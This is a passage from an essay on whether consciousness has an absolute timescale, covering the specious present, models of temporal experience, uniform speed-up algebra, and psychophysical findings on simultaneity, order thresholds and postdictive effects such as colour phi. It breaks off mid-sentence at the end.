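# Integration Windows, the Specious Present and Whether Consciousness Has an Absolute Timescale

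## What it means for experience to have a timescale

Human perception has characteristic durations. Two flashes a few thousandths of a second apart look like a single flash. Someone who watches a bird cross a window sees it fly, rather than inferring its motion from a series of positions. Psychologists have measured such durations in milliseconds and seconds since the nineteenth century. It is an open question whether their absolute length matters to experience or the figures only reflect how fast human nervous tissue happens to run.

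In a uniform speed-up, every process in a person's brain would run faster by the same factor k, say a thousand, while the order and relative timing of the processes stayed the same. The person's experience might be the same as before but take a thousandth of the time. It might instead feel shorter, so that a whole afternoon felt like a quarter of a minute. Or there might be no experience at all, because nothing in the brain lasted long enough. The case has some practical relevance because electronic circuits can pass signals millions of times faster than neurons do, as Mogensen notes in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025).

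### The specious present

The present is a point on a timeline that has no length and separates the past from the future. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid held that we can sense only what is happening at that point, so strictly speaking nobody perceives motion. In his view, a person perceives an object's current position and remembers its earlier ones.

People see some motions as motion, but not others. Andersen gives the example of a clock's hour hand in *The Development of the 'Specious Present' and James' Views on Temporal Experience*. Nobody sees the hand move, but people remember where it was and conclude that it has moved. A very fast object appears only as a blur or a line. Between these extremes, people see the movement itself. This seems possible only if experience covers a stretch of time long enough to include some of the movement.

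The specious present is the short span of time that a person seems to experience as present all at once, and within which the person perceives change directly. William James made the term famous in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), where he wrote that the experienced present is "no knife-edge, but a saddle-back", with some breadth to sit on and a view in both directions. James took the term from a book by "E.R. Clay", and scholars repeated the name for about a century without knowing who he was. Andersen identifies him as E. Robert Kelly, a Boston cigar manufacturer who retired early, took up philosophy and published *The Alternative* anonymously in 1882. Kelly's examples were a bar of a song, whose notes all seem present to the listener, and a meteor, whose changes of place all seem present to the watcher. He called this present specious because he thought its contents were really in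 the recent past.

Shadworth Hodgson, an English philosopher whom James also cited, independently arrived at much the same idea as Kelly and named it the "empiric present". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness*, the historian Emily Thomas has found earlier work by mid-eighteenth-century English writers, as well as experiments in which Herschel tried to measure the shortest duration anyone can experience. Estimates of the length of the specious present now range from about a third of a second to several seconds, partly because researchers have not all measured the same thing.

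### Three models of temporal experience

A listener who hears do, then re, then mi has three experiences in a row, but does not necessarily have an experience *of* three notes in a row. Barry Dainton's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this difference with five people who stand in line facing a tennis match with their eyes shut. Each in turn opens their eyes for an instant. Together they have a succession of glimpses, but none of them sees the ball move.

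On the **cinematic model**, the listener's stream of consciousness is a rapid series of snapshots, each containing a very brief part of the sound but no change. Philippe Chuard, who defends the model, accepts that people *seem* to hear one note give way to the next. He argues that the quick succession of snapshots, the gradual differences between them, memory and a failure to detect small gaps are together enough to explain why.

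On the **retentional model**, the listener really hears the succession, and does so at a single moment. When mi sounds, the momentary experience presents mi as happening now and, through "retentions", re and do as just past. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, developed the best-known version, which also includes an openness to whatever comes next. Many recent supporters treat the experience as a representation. An experience that lasts almost no time can represent an interval, just as the word "red" can stand for red without being red.

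On the **extensional model**, the hearing itself stretches over time and has earlier and later parts. Bertrand Russell and John Foster explained how such stretches can join up without the listener hearing any note twice. The experience of do-re overlaps with the experience of re-mi, and the two share a single hearing of re. Dainton defends a theory of this kind.

These models differ on what a figure in milliseconds would measure. A cinematic theorist would take it to measure the rate at which snapshots follow one another. A retentional theorist distinguishes two durations, the interval that an experience presents and the much shorter time that the experience itself takes. For an extensional theorist, the two should be roughly equal, in line with a principle stated by the philosopher Izchak Miller that a content is before the mind for exactly as long as the act of presenting it takes.

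On the extensional model, that principle does not have to mean that an experience of a one-second note lasts a second. Ian Phillips, a philosopher whose position is close to the extensional model, holds that experience shares the temporal structure of what it seems to present, and he lists simultaneity, succession, order and *relative* duration as the features it shares. A uniform speed-up changes none of these. So a person can accept any of the three models and still not know what would happen to the thousandfold faster brain.

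### Four durations in one perception

Asking how long an experience lasts is ambiguous. In a supplement to the encyclopedia entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Specious Present*, Dainton separates four durations with the help of a shooting star that is visible for about a second:

- the duration of the event, here the star's fall;
- the duration of the stimulus, here the time for which light from the star strikes the watcher's retinas;
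- the duration of the experience in clock time, from the moment the watcher starts to see the streak until the seeing ends;
- the felt duration of the experience, which is how long it feels.

In daily life, the durations of an event, the stimulus it produces and the resulting experience agree well enough that nobody needs to separate them. A violinist who plays two notes of equal length can trust the audience to hear them as equal. But the durations can differ at each step from event to experience. If a sound engineer compresses a recording in time, the stimulus becomes shorter than the event that produced it. A flash of 1 millisecond can cause a visual experience of 100 to 400 milliseconds. Experience also starts somewhere between 60 and 500 milliseconds after the stimulus, depending on the person, the sense and the task.

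Felt duration can also differ from clock time. A minute spent waiting for water to boil feels longer than a minute. Dainton calls units of felt duration "seconds*", so the minute at the stove lasts more than sixty seconds*. On the retentional model, however, felt duration belongs to the content of each momentary experience. Someone watching a falling star has a series of these experiences, each with its own felt duration.

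Clock time here means time on a clock that travels with the subject, which physicists call proper time. In relativity, observers moving relative to one another may disagree about how long somebody's headache lasted, but, as Mogensen points out, they all agree on what an ideal clock carried by the sufferer showed. So a space traveller whose brain and wristwatch both run slow as seen from Earth has not slowed down in the sense meant here.

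Felt duration also differs from judged duration, which is how long a person believes something lasted. Mogensen imagines someone who is in pain for six minutes but always believes, before, during and after, that the pain lasts no more than five. This belief does not make her any better off. The distinction makes evidence hard to interpret, because an experimenter controls the stimulus and records a response, but has to infer the rest. Mogensen finds that almost all published psychology of time perception concerns judged duration. What felt duration consists in is also disputed.

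### Three claims about milliseconds

The phrase "consciousness has a timescale" can express three quite different claims.

The most modest claim is that human integration windows have stable values in milliseconds. An integration window is the span of time over which a neural or perceptual process combines inputs into one result, and whether a given window has a stable length is an empirical question. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, neuroscientists who developed the integrated information theory of consciousness, give such a figure when they describe each experience as "encompassing a hundred milliseconds or so". The figure may be sound and still show little about consciousness in general, just as the fairly steady rhythm of a resting human heart doesn't show that a heart beating ten times as fast would not be a heart.

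A far stronger claim is that experience requires some window to fall within a certain range of clock time. This implies that a uniform speed-up could end experience, for instance by shortening a 100-millisecond window to 0.1 milliseconds. If the range has an upper limit, a slow-down could do the same. The claim covers any mind, whatever it is made of, and it is easy to infer mistakenly from human data. Even if no human brain has ever supported a conscious episode shorter than 100 milliseconds, that could be a fact only about human brains, which all run at about the same speed.

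A further claim is that clock time fixes how long an experience feels. In its crudest form, this is hard to reconcile with the boiling pan, unless the cook only judged the minute at the stove to be long and did not feel it as long. On a more careful version, if two minds pass through the same states in the same order and proportions, but one takes a thousand times as long, the slower mind's experience feels longer. The fast brain would then be conscious, but its afternoon would feel very short.

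The absolute-timescale view is that whether experience occurs, or what it is like, depends on how long the underlying processes take in clock time, so speeding them all up uniformly could end or change the experience. One version is that experience requires an integration window within a certain range of durations. Another is that clock time determines how long an experience feels. A person can consistently accept either version without the other. The relative-timescale view is that only the order and relative durations of the processes matter, so a uniform speed-up would leave the experience the same, though it would take less clock time.

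If an integration window lasted 100 milliseconds in every person ever tested, that would be consistent with both the absolute-timescale and relative-timescale views. It fits the relative view because people have much the same neurons running at much the same speed. On that view, the window would shrink to a tenth of a millisecond if everything else in the brain ran a thousand times faster. Measuring the window more precisely therefore doesn't help decide between the views. An experiment would have to change the speed of some process and test whether the window's length changes too.

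### What a uniform speed-up does to a system

Part of the relative-timescale view is plain mathematics. Let x be the complete state of a system at a given moment, such as the activity of every neuron in a brain, and let u(t) be the input at time t. Suppose that the current state and the current input together determine how fast the state changes:

dx/dt = F(x, u(t))

Here F is the rule that turns a state and an input into a rate of change. Now imagine a copy, with state y, in which every process runs k times faster and whose input also arrives k times faster:

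dy/dt = kF(y, u(kt))

Start the copy in the same state as the original. To find out what it does, take the original's history and play it back k times faster, which means setting y(t) = x(kt). By the chain rule of calculus, this speeded history changes at k times the original's rate:

dy/dt = k · x′(kt) = kF(x(kt), u(kt)) = kF(y, u(kt))

That is the copy's rule. If F is reasonably smooth, a rule and a starting state allow only one history, so the copy must follow this one. It passes through the same states as the original, in the same order, in 1/k of the time. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, use this change of variable for recurrent neural networks, whose state at one step feeds into the next. Livi (2025), in *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks*, restates it and interprets the factor as a global update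 rate.

The system's windows shrink along with everything else. In a simple case that Tallec and Ollivier work out, the memory of an input fades exponentially once the input stops, over a time proportional to 1/k. If a unit's trace of a flash decays with a time constant of 100 milliseconds, about 74 per cent of the trace remains to combine with a second flash 30 milliseconds after the first. In a copy that runs a thousand times faster, the time constant is 0.1 milliseconds, and the same 74 per cent remains after 0.03 milliseconds.

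Things go differently if the brain speeds up and the world does not. The copy's rule is then dy/dt = kF(y, u(t)). Measure time in the copy's own units by writing s = kt, so that k of these units go by in each ordinary second. The rule becomes:

dy/ds = F(y, u(s/k))

This is the original rule with an input that unfolds k times more slowly, so the fast copy behaves as the original would if its input were stretched k times. For a brain running a thousand times faster, a three-second sentence is spread over the equivalent of fifty minutes. Two flashes 30 milliseconds apart affect the fast unit as flashes 30 seconds apart would affect the ordinary one, and the effect of the first has disappeared by the time the second arrives.

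An experimenter can easily speed up a recording played to a volunteer, but cannot make the volunteer's brain run a thousand times faster. The same algebra covers both cases.

| Speed of the system | Speed of the input | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| k times faster | k times faster | The same states as before, in 1/k of the time |
| k times faster | Unchanged | The states of the original under an input stretched k times, in 1/k of the time |
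| Unchanged | k times faster | The states that a system k times slower would pass through under the unchanged input |

Which states occur depends on the ratio between the two speeds. A system that cannot adjust its own speed may cope badly when that ratio changes. Tallec and Ollivier observe that inserting a few blanks between the items of a sequence can make a task impossible for an ordinary recurrent network to learn. In their tests, networks had to recall the previous character of a random sequence. This is trivial unless the sequence is stretched by repeating every character. Networks with a learnable speed factor still solved the task without error when the stretching was uniform.

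The exact result holds only if everything scales. Signal delays along nerve fibres must also shrink by the factor k, and random noise must speed up to match. If the brain is to act as well as receive input, the body must speed up too. If a brain ran a thousand times faster but reached for a cup with an ordinary arm, the wait to feel the handle would be a thousand times too long relative to the brain's own processes.

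If everything does scale, the derivation determines which states occur and how the system behaves. Suppose the original hears a tone and reports that it lasted about a second. The copy, whose input is also sped up, makes the same report about a one-millisecond tone, in speech a thousand times faster. It answers every question about the specious present as the original does and notices nothing odd. Mogensen similarly remarks that if the passage of time itself sped up or slowed down, people would speed up or slow down with it and presumably would not notice.

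A supporter of the absolute-timescale view can accept the algebra and the copy's reports, yet deny that the copy has any experience, or any that feels a second long. Concluding that the same states bring the same experience requires a further premise, that experience depends on the states, their order and their proportions but not on how fast they go by, and this premise is in dispute. Abstract models of computation leave out elapsed time, but that gives the premise little support, since Mogensen, for one, counts the omission as a known limitation of the models.

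A perfectly uniform speed-up could not show which of the two views is right, because both imply the same reports. Researchers can only study imperfect cases, such as speeding up a sound while the listener's brain keeps its usual pace, or cooling one part of a nervous system while the rest stays warm. Each of these changes the speed of some processes relative to others, which can affect the behavior of people and animals.

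## Behavioural measurements of the shortest windows

When two events are close enough in time, people take them for one. To find a simultaneity threshold, an experimenter presents many pairs of flashes, clicks or taps, varies the gap, and asks each time whether the two were simultaneous. An order threshold is the shortest gap at which a person can tell which event came first, and the experimenter finds it by asking that question instead.

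### Telling two events apart

In the nineteenth century, the Austrian physiologist Sigmund Exner found that people could hear two clicks as double when about 2 milliseconds separated them. Two sparks side by side stopped looking successive when the gap fell below 44 milliseconds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Relevant Empirical Findings (Psychology, Psychophysics, Neuroscience)* reports that Susan Pockett repeated the measurements with modern equipment in 2003. Her participants began to see two flashes at a gap of 45 to 50 milliseconds, close to Exner's figure. They could tell a double click from a single one at a gap of 2 milliseconds, but they did not hear two distinct clicks until the gap reached 10 to 20 milliseconds.

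People can detect a difference in timing without experiencing one thing after another. White (2018), in *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?*, gives the example of locating a sound. The brain uses differences of microseconds between a sound's arrival at the two ears to work out where it came from, but the listener hears one sound in one place until the difference reaches about 5 milliseconds.

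People usually need a longer gap to judge the order of two events. In a much-cited 1961 study, Hirsh and Sherrick found that practised participants needed about 20 milliseconds, whether the events were sights, sounds or touches. The German psychologist Ernst Pöppel put the figure at about 30 milliseconds for all the senses, and writers most often repeat his figure. Such agreement between the senses would be striking, because their simultaneity thresholds differ. The encyclopedia puts these thresholds at roughly 2 to 3 milliseconds for hearing, 10 for touch and 20 for vision.

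The agreement looks weaker on inspection. Hirsh and Sherrick's 20 milliseconds was the gap at which people judged the order correctly 75 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the gap, with no sudden jump, and White notes that a 90 per cent criterion would have given 40 milliseconds. In a later study by Kanabus and colleagues, which Pöppel cited in support, participants needed more than 40 milliseconds to reach 75 per cent. Yet listeners did better than chance at only 5 milliseconds, and accuracy in both hearing and vision kept improving up to about 150 milliseconds.

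The threshold also depends on what people have to put in order. Fink and colleagues (2006) obtained these values for four kinds of pair:

| Pair of events | Order threshold |
|---|---|
| Tones of different pitch | 31 ms |
| Identical visual stimuli in different places | 47 ms |
| Clicks, one to each ear | 58 ms |
| Different colours in the same place | 107 ms |

Other experimenters have found order thresholds below 5 milliseconds. Results vary with the intensity and length of the stimuli, the participant's age and, for taps on the hands, whether the arms are crossed. Thresholds also differ between people doing the same task. In one of Kristofferson's simultaneity experiments, the average threshold was 54 milliseconds, but individual thresholds ranged from 33 to 77. White surveyed the published thresholds and found them spread over a wide range, with no obvious peak at 30 milliseconds or anywhere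 else. The familiar range of "30 to 100 milliseconds" is therefore only a rough summary of many measurements, some of which fall well outside it.

Some procedures give stable numbers. Brecher (1932) measured the gap people needed to separate events in a repeating series and got 55.3 milliseconds for touch and 56.9 for vision, with very little variation among 14 participants. Elliott and Giersch (2016), in *What Happens in a Moment*, report that a similar procedure in 2007 gave 61 milliseconds. They point out that in a repeating series, people have to separate each pair of events from the pairs before and after it, as well as compare the two events within it. Brecher's numbers may be reliable for that task, but other tasks give different numbers for touch and vision.

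The brain can register the order of two stimuli even when a person doesn't notice the gap between them. Giersch and her colleagues showed people two stimuli, one on each side of a screen, and asked them to press a left or right key to say whether the two were simultaneous. At a gap of 17 milliseconds, people answered "simultaneous" as often as they did when there was no gap. But their key presses leaned towards the side of the second stimulus, so at least one process in the brain had not treated the pair as simultaneous. In *Tracking Visual Events in Time in the Absence of Time Perception*, Poncelet and Giersch (2015) showed people two empty frames that appeared 17 milliseconds apart, one of which filled in a tenth of a second later. People responded faster when the second frame filled in than when the first did, although they could not detect which had appeared second.

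### Flicker and visible persistence

A threshold is a limit on what a person can discriminate, not the length of an experience. Someone may need a 50-millisecond gap to see two flashes as successive, yet see each flash for much longer than that.

The same caution applies to the flicker-fusion frequency, the rate of flicker above which a light looks steady. An experimenter typically raises the rate until the flicker disappears, lowers it until the flicker returns, and averages the two values. In people, the threshold ranges from about 15 flashes a second in very dim light to around 60 in bright light, and it also depends on the size of the light and where it falls on the retina. At 60 flashes a second, a cycle lasts about 17 milliseconds. This shows how fast a change the viewer can detect, but it doesn't imply that the viewer's experience of the light lasts 17 milliseconds.

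Even within vision, different tasks have different limits. Cinema runs at 24 images a second, which is enough for motion to look smooth. But a bright light flashing at that rate visibly flickers, so film projectors traditionally flash each image two or three times.

People can also keep seeing a stimulus after it ends, which is why a person can write a name in the dark with a moving torch. This effect, called visible persistence, lets people see a 1-millisecond flash for a tenth of a second or more. How long it lasts depends on the flash and on how well the eye has adapted to the light. Weichselgartner and Sperling (1985) distinguish two ways of measuring it. Some researchers measure the delay between when a stimulus ends and when it seems to end. Others ask people to judge when it appeared and when it disappeared, and take the difference as its apparent duration.

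Persistence is longest for very brief flashes, shrinks as the stimulus gets longer, and is absent for stimuli longer than about 100 to 130 milliseconds. White cites Farrell's explanation that this is a compromise, because a longer-lasting image gives the visual system more time to analyse a brief stimulus but would also leave a smear behind anything that moved.

### The shortest possible percept

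Robert Efron tried to measure experience more directly. In *The measurement of perceptual durations* (1972), he argued that consciousness can be measured in time even if it has no mass or size. In experiments published in 1970, he estimated how long sensations lasted from people's judgements of when they began and ended. All stimuli shorter than about 120 to 130 milliseconds seemed to produce a sensation of the same minimum length, which Efron put at 120 to 240 milliseconds for vision and 120 to 170 milliseconds for hearing.

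Efron also tested whether longer sensations came in whole multiples of the minimum, as they would if experience consisted of identical blocks. If each block lasted 130 milliseconds, a sensation could last 130, 260 or 390 milliseconds, but not 200. He found that, above the minimum, sensations lengthened smoothly with the stimulus.

Efron's minimum comes closest of the behavioural figures to a shortest duration for experience itself, so it matters most to anyone who thinks experience needs a certain amount of clock time. But it relies on people's judgements of when a sensation stops. Penner (1975), in *The perception of offset*, showed that Efron's results follow from a simpler model in which the sensory response outlasts the stimulus and each person has their own criterion for judging that the sensation has stopped.

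The criterion people use to decide when a flash is over could greatly affect its measured duration. Suppose two people's nervous systems respond identically to a flash, and the response fades exponentially with a time constant of 50 milliseconds. If one person calls the flash over when the response has fallen to half its strength, they will do so after about 35 milliseconds. If the other waits until only a twentieth is left, they will take about 150 milliseconds, and their experience would seem to last more than four times as long. There may be no sharp moment at which the sensation ends, in which case the experimenter's figure partly reflects the criterion people choose.

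Other estimates of the shortest percept go as low as 25 milliseconds, depending on the task. If Penner's model is right, Efron's minimum would shrink in a uniform speed-up, like any other fading response.

### Binding sight and sound

Combining sight and hearing poses a timing problem. Light from an event reaches an observer before the sound does, but the auditory system works faster than the visual system. A constant correction would not be enough, because the sound's delay depends on how far away its source is.

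People tolerate quite large timing mismatches between sight and sound. Wilson (2022), in *Windows on Time*, gives the example of a video whose soundtrack is out of sync. The voice still seems to come from the speaker's mouth up to a delay of about 75 to 125 milliseconds. Beyond that, the viewer has the impression of two separate sources. Elliott and Giersch cite a range of 100 to 200 milliseconds for noticing that a sight and a sound are out of sync.

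A different task gives a window about a tenth as long. People react faster to a light and a sound together than to either alone, and Harrar and colleagues (2016) varied the timing of the two. The benefit was greatest when the light and sound occurred simultaneously, even though their signals would then reach the brain's sensory areas at different times. The window for this effect was no longer than 10 milliseconds. The brain can therefore register the relative timing of a sight and a sound quite precisely and still attribute them to the same event when they are 100 milliseconds apart, whether or not they seem simultaneous.

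### Pöppel's units of 30 milliseconds

Pöppel proposed that many of these results reflect a common rhythm in which the brain processes events in successive units of about 30 milliseconds. Events within one unit would seem simultaneous, whichever senses they came through, while events in different units could seem successive. This would explain a shared order threshold and give the brain a simple way to coordinate signals from different senses.

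Pöppel's main evidence came from reaction times. If the brain can pass on a result only at the end of a unit, a response that just misses one opportunity has to wait about 30 milliseconds for the next, so reaction times should cluster at regular intervals. In 1970, Pöppel reported peaks about 30 milliseconds apart for choices about both sights and sounds. For these peaks to show up, each stimulus would have to restart the rhythm. Otherwise the rhythm would be at a different point in its cycle on every trial, and the peaks would blur together.

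But peaks can appear by chance. Vroon (1974) generated 1,200 random values around a single average and sorted them into bins 30 milliseconds wide. Strong peaks appeared at about 45 and 90 milliseconds, although the data contained no rhythm. Vorberg and Schwartz calculated that Pöppel would have needed at least fifty times as much data to establish his pattern.

In 1993, the French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene produced the best evidence that reaction times have a rhythm. He timed responses to the nearest millisecond and analysed each person's data separately with Fourier analysis, a mathematical method for finding repeating cycles. In one visual task, people were more likely to respond at, say, 210, 240 or 270 milliseconds than at 200, 230 or 250. Averaging across people removed the pattern because their cycles had different lengths. Cycles were also longer for harder tasks and much shorter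 for sounds, at around 12 milliseconds. These differences are evidence against a single 30-millisecond rhythm for all the senses.

Wilson adds that the rhythm might come from movement rather than perception, because Dehaene's participants had to press a button and the brain's control of movement has its own cycles. The hypothesis is also unclear about what happens within a unit. If everything in a unit seems simultaneous, people who can tell that two events were separate should also know which came first, yet they often report being unsure. Wilson allows that they may be more willing to say "not together" than to commit to an order.

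Wilson finds the evidence from reaction times and from binding across the senses suggestive, but thinks it points to several overlapping windows with different functions. Some might follow one another in steps and others might slide continuously. White is more sceptical and concludes that the 30-millisecond unit lacks support. The results vary enough between senses and tasks to reject one universal unit, but local rhythms could still exist.

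### Fixed moments or a sliding window

A 100-millisecond window could begin where the last one ended, or it could move forward continuously so that it always covers the latest 100 milliseconds. In 1968 the British psychologist Alan Allport devised a test that could distinguish these possibilities even if the exact length of the window was unknown.

Allport showed horizontal lines on an oscilloscope one at a time, each in the next position, and repeated the sequence. When the cycle was fast enough, observers saw all the lines at once. When it was slightly slower, they saw a dark gap move through the display, and the direction it moved was the crucial observation.

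Suppose there are twelve lines and the window holds eleven. If the windows are fixed and follow one another, the first contains lines 1 to 11 and misses line 12. The second starts with line 12, continues with lines 1 to 10 and misses line 11. The third misses line 10. The gap therefore moves backwards, against the order in which the lines appear. A sliding window always contains the latest eleven lines, so the missing line is always the one about to appear, and the gap moves forwards.

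Allport's observers saw the gap move forwards. This is strong evidence against fixed moments whose contents all look simultaneous, but not against integration windows in general, because people can combine what they see over a tenth of a second without perceiving the world in steps of that length.

Efron and Lee (1971), in *The Visual Persistence of a Moving Stroboscopically Illuminated Object*, used brief flashes to light a rotating disc marked with a line. If each flash remains visible for 100 milliseconds and the flashes are 50 milliseconds apart, a viewer should see two lines at once. Efron and Lee found that the number of visible lines changed smoothly with the interval between flashes, whereas White argues that fixed frames should have produced steps. Perceptual moments could still fit the results, but only if their length varied with the brightness and colour of the light and the state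 of the viewer's eyes. Ordinary persistence of vision explains the same results without that assumption.

In an experiment by Di Lollo and Wilson (1978), people had to find the one empty position in a five-by-five grid. Dots filled the other 24 positions but appeared in three groups, so people could find the gap only by combining the groups. The experimenters made the first group start earlier and last longer, while keeping the time between its end and the start of the last group at 10 milliseconds. The longer the first group stayed on, the more often people mistook one of its positions for the empty one, so the 10-millisecond interval alone did not determine whether the groups fell into one frame. Visible persistence explains the errors, because a longer stimulus leaves less of an image behind to combine with the next.

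White suggests that a supporter of frames could give up the idea that everything in a frame seems simultaneous. A frame would then be the period between two updates of conscious perception, and an update could include the information that one click came 5 milliseconds before another. Even a very fine order threshold would then be compatible with updates 100 or even several hundred milliseconds apart.

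## Experiments on whether perception is discrete or continuous

Discrete perception is the view that the content of conscious perception changes in steps rather than continuously. Experience could still seem smooth, as a film does even though it consists of still images. If perception proceeds in steps, something in the brain must determine how long each step lasts.

### Four models

On the snapshot model, the brain samples the world at intervals, as a surveillance camera does, and each sample becomes a conscious percept. This model does not easily explain how people perceive very brief events. Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016) point out in *Time Slices* that people can see motion between two stimuli only 3 milliseconds apart. A camera that took a picture every 40 milliseconds would miss one of them.

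Perception might instead be a continuous stream with a delay. Each stimulus takes time to process, and a person experiences it as soon as the processing ends. Arstila calls this the "simple view" in *The Time of Experience and the Experience of Time*. It implies that people experience events in the order the brain finishes processing them.

In the sliding-window model, experience is also continuous, but each moment of it draws on a stretch of recent input. This model fits Allport's result with the moving gap.

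Herzog and his co-authors proposed a two-stage model, which *All in Good Time* (Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig, 2020) defends with later evidence. In the unconscious stage, the brain analyses a scene almost continuously and with fine temporal resolution, for up to about 400 milliseconds. Then all the features of the scene, including their timing, become conscious at once. One detector labels a flash "green" and another labels it "50 milliseconds long", and the percept contains both labels without itself lasting 50 milliseconds. On this model, an order threshold measures the temporal resolution of the unconscious stage, not how long a percept lasts. Percepts also have no fixed rhythm. Herzog and his co-authors suggest that a percept arises when the brain's activity settles into a stable pattern, called an attractor state, which takes longer for some scenes than for others.

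### Colour phi and other postdictive effects

In the colour phi effect, a disc of one colour appears briefly, followed by a disc of another colour a short distance away, and people see a single disc that moves across and abruptly changes colour about halfway. Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau reported the effect in 1976, using a sequence that took about 350 milliseconds. If the first disc is red and the second green, the moving disc seems to turn green before the green disc has appeared. The brain cannot know in advance where the second disc will be or what colour it will have, so it must construct the movement and the colour change afterwards.

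Colour phi is a case of postdiction, in which a later stimulus changes how a person consciously perceives an earlier one. Postdiction also occurs in touch. In the cutaneous rabbit illusion, people who are tapped quickly at the wrist and then near the elbow feel taps hopping along the arm between the two places.

Some postdictive effects span several hundred milliseconds. White, in a letter to the journal *Inference* (2022), describes how Khuu and colleagues presented three flashes in one place and then two in another. People saw the third flash displaced towards the fourth, even when the two were 300 milliseconds apart. *Individual alpha frequency tACS modifies the detection of space–time optical illusion* (2025) reports a similar illusion in 33 people at intervals of 250 and 500 milliseconds, though at these lengths attention may contribute as well as perception.

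These effects are hard to reconcile with the simple view. The brain has to process the second disc before it can work out the motion, so on that view people should experience the disc first and the motion afterwards, but they report the opposite order.

A sliding window may do better. Fekete, Van de Cruys and colleagues (2018), in *In the interest of saving time*, accept that perception is postdictive but deny that this makes it discrete. If experience lags slightly behind the world, the brain can interpret an event using what happens just before and just after it. They cite a model by Rao and colleagues that does this with a delay of about 100 milliseconds and can run continuously.

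Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019), in *Building perception block by block*, reply by tracing what the window contains as it slides. At first it contains only a blank screen. Then it contains the first disc alone, so the person should see a stationary disc. When it contains both discs, the person should see motion, and when only the second disc remains, another stationary disc. In fact, people see one moving disc and no stationary ones. This is a good objection to a rigid window whose contents are conscious at every position, but a weaker one to a continuous process that can revise its earlier results. The philosopher Rick Grush proposes such a process. As Arstila explains it, a person's experience at one moment may represent the screen as having just been empty, while the experience a moment later represents movement during that same interval.

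Fekete and colleagues also object to the idea that a single brain state could produce the experience of the disc's whole journey. If it did, either the person would not really experience the disc in different places at different times, or the experience would change while the brain state stayed the same, which would mean that physical processes do not determine consciousness. They argue that a discrete theory needs a series of brain states to avoid both problems. Ten positions in 350 milliseconds would require about 29 changes a second. They used recordings from the visual cortex of an awake monkey to predict how the tissue would respond to abrupt switches. The predicted response followed 2 switches a second in distinct steps, but at 20 a second the steps blurred into a smooth response.

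Doerig and colleagues deny that the brain needs a separate state for each position. A motion detector can represent an entire movement with a single unchanging output, and on their theory the experience of motion only seems to extend in time. They place themselves close to illusionism, the view that the felt qualities of experience only seem to exist as distinct entities. The monkey recordings therefore count against rapid snapshots more than against the two-stage model, which needs only two or three updates a second. But the model requires a momentary state to be enough for an experience of motion, which retentional theorists accept and extensional theorists deny.

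### Dennett and Kinsbourne on the timing of consciousness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne drew a more radical conclusion from colour phi in *Time and the Observer* (1992). They compared two accounts. In the first, which they called "Stalinesque" after show trials with a prepared script, the brain delays conscious experience until it has registered the second disc and filled in the motion. In the second, which they called "Orwellian" after the rewriting of history in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the person consciously sees two stationary discs, but the brain at once replaces the memory of them with a memory of motion.

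The person would say the same thing on either account. Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that brain recordings would not help, because supporters of the two accounts could agree about what the brain does and when, and disagree only about which events to call conscious. Dennett and Kinsbourne concluded that, over such short intervals, there is no fact about which account is correct.

Their argument depends on distinguishing the time a brain process represents from the time when it occurs. In the sentence "The train left after the rain began", the train comes first, although the rain began before the train left. Likewise, the brain could process the second disc before it works out the motion, yet represent the motion as coming first.

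Fekete and colleagues accept that the brain need not use time to represent time, but they insist that a person's experiences have a definite order and that the underlying brain events must occur in the same order. If Dennett and Kinsbourne are right, it makes no sense to ask whether a percept became conscious 100 or 400 milliseconds after a flash. An experimenter could still measure how long the brain remains able to change its interpretation, but could not treat the end of that period as the moment when consciousness begins.

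### Vernier fusion and magnetic stimulation

A vernier is a vertical line broken in the middle, with its lower half shifted slightly to the left or right. If a second vernier with the opposite shift follows in the same place, people see a single line whose shift is a weighted average of the two. Scharnowski and colleagues (2009), in *Long-lasting modulation of feature integration by transcranial magnetic stimulation*, used this fusion to find out how long the brain keeps information about each vernier.

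They showed each vernier for 30 milliseconds, with no gap between them, and adjusted the shifts until people reported each direction equally often. They then applied a magnetic pulse over the visual cortex, at the back of the head, at various times up to 420 milliseconds after the first vernier appeared. Pulses at 45 to 120 milliseconds made the second vernier dominate people's reports, while pulses at 145 to 370 milliseconds made the first dominate. *Long-lasting visual integration of form, motion, and color as revealed by visual masking* describes similar results with flashes of light instead of magnetic pulses.

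The brain must therefore keep some trace of both verniers for about 370 milliseconds, although the display lasts only 60. Herzog and colleagues infer that the percept cannot become conscious until about 400 milliseconds, because the brain has not finished combining the verniers before then. They also argue that the brain does not simply smooth the input, because people would then see the first shift, then a mixture, then the second shift. Instead, people see one unchanging line.

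However, the experiment does not rule out an earlier conscious percept. A person might see a fused line after 150 milliseconds, and a later pulse might change both the percept and the memory of it. Concluding that consciousness starts only when the pulse loses its effect requires assuming that a conscious percept cannot change without the person noticing, which an Orwellian account denies.

Late cues raise the same problem. Claire Sergent and colleagues found in 2013 that people detected a stimulus better when a cue drew their attention to its location, even if the cue came 400 milliseconds after the stimulus. In *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word after its sensory trace is gone* (2026), a late cue let people become aware of a word that another image had masked. The brain can evidently store information unconsciously and use it later, but this does not show that it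 must wait several hundred milliseconds before every percept.

### Offsets in a moving stream

The best evidence for separate windows comes from a display called sequential metacontrast. A vertical line appears in the centre of a screen for 20 milliseconds, followed by a series of paired lines, each pair farther from the centre. People see two streams moving outwards, but the later lines make the central one invisible. If the central line is a vernier, with one half shifted slightly sideways, the whole stream seems to have that shift, even though the other lines are straight. If a later line has the opposite shift, the two can cancel.

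In *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019) first varied the time between two opposite shifts. When the second shift came 290 milliseconds after the first, none of their ten participants could report the direction of the first, even when told to concentrate on it. At 450 milliseconds, about half could. At 570 milliseconds, participants who had been given no explanation of the display reported the direction of the second shift.

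A further experiment tested whether closeness in time explains which shifts combine. Suppose the central line shifts left at 0 milliseconds, a later line shifts right at 330 milliseconds, and another shifts left at 490 milliseconds. The actual directions varied, but the pattern of results was as follows:
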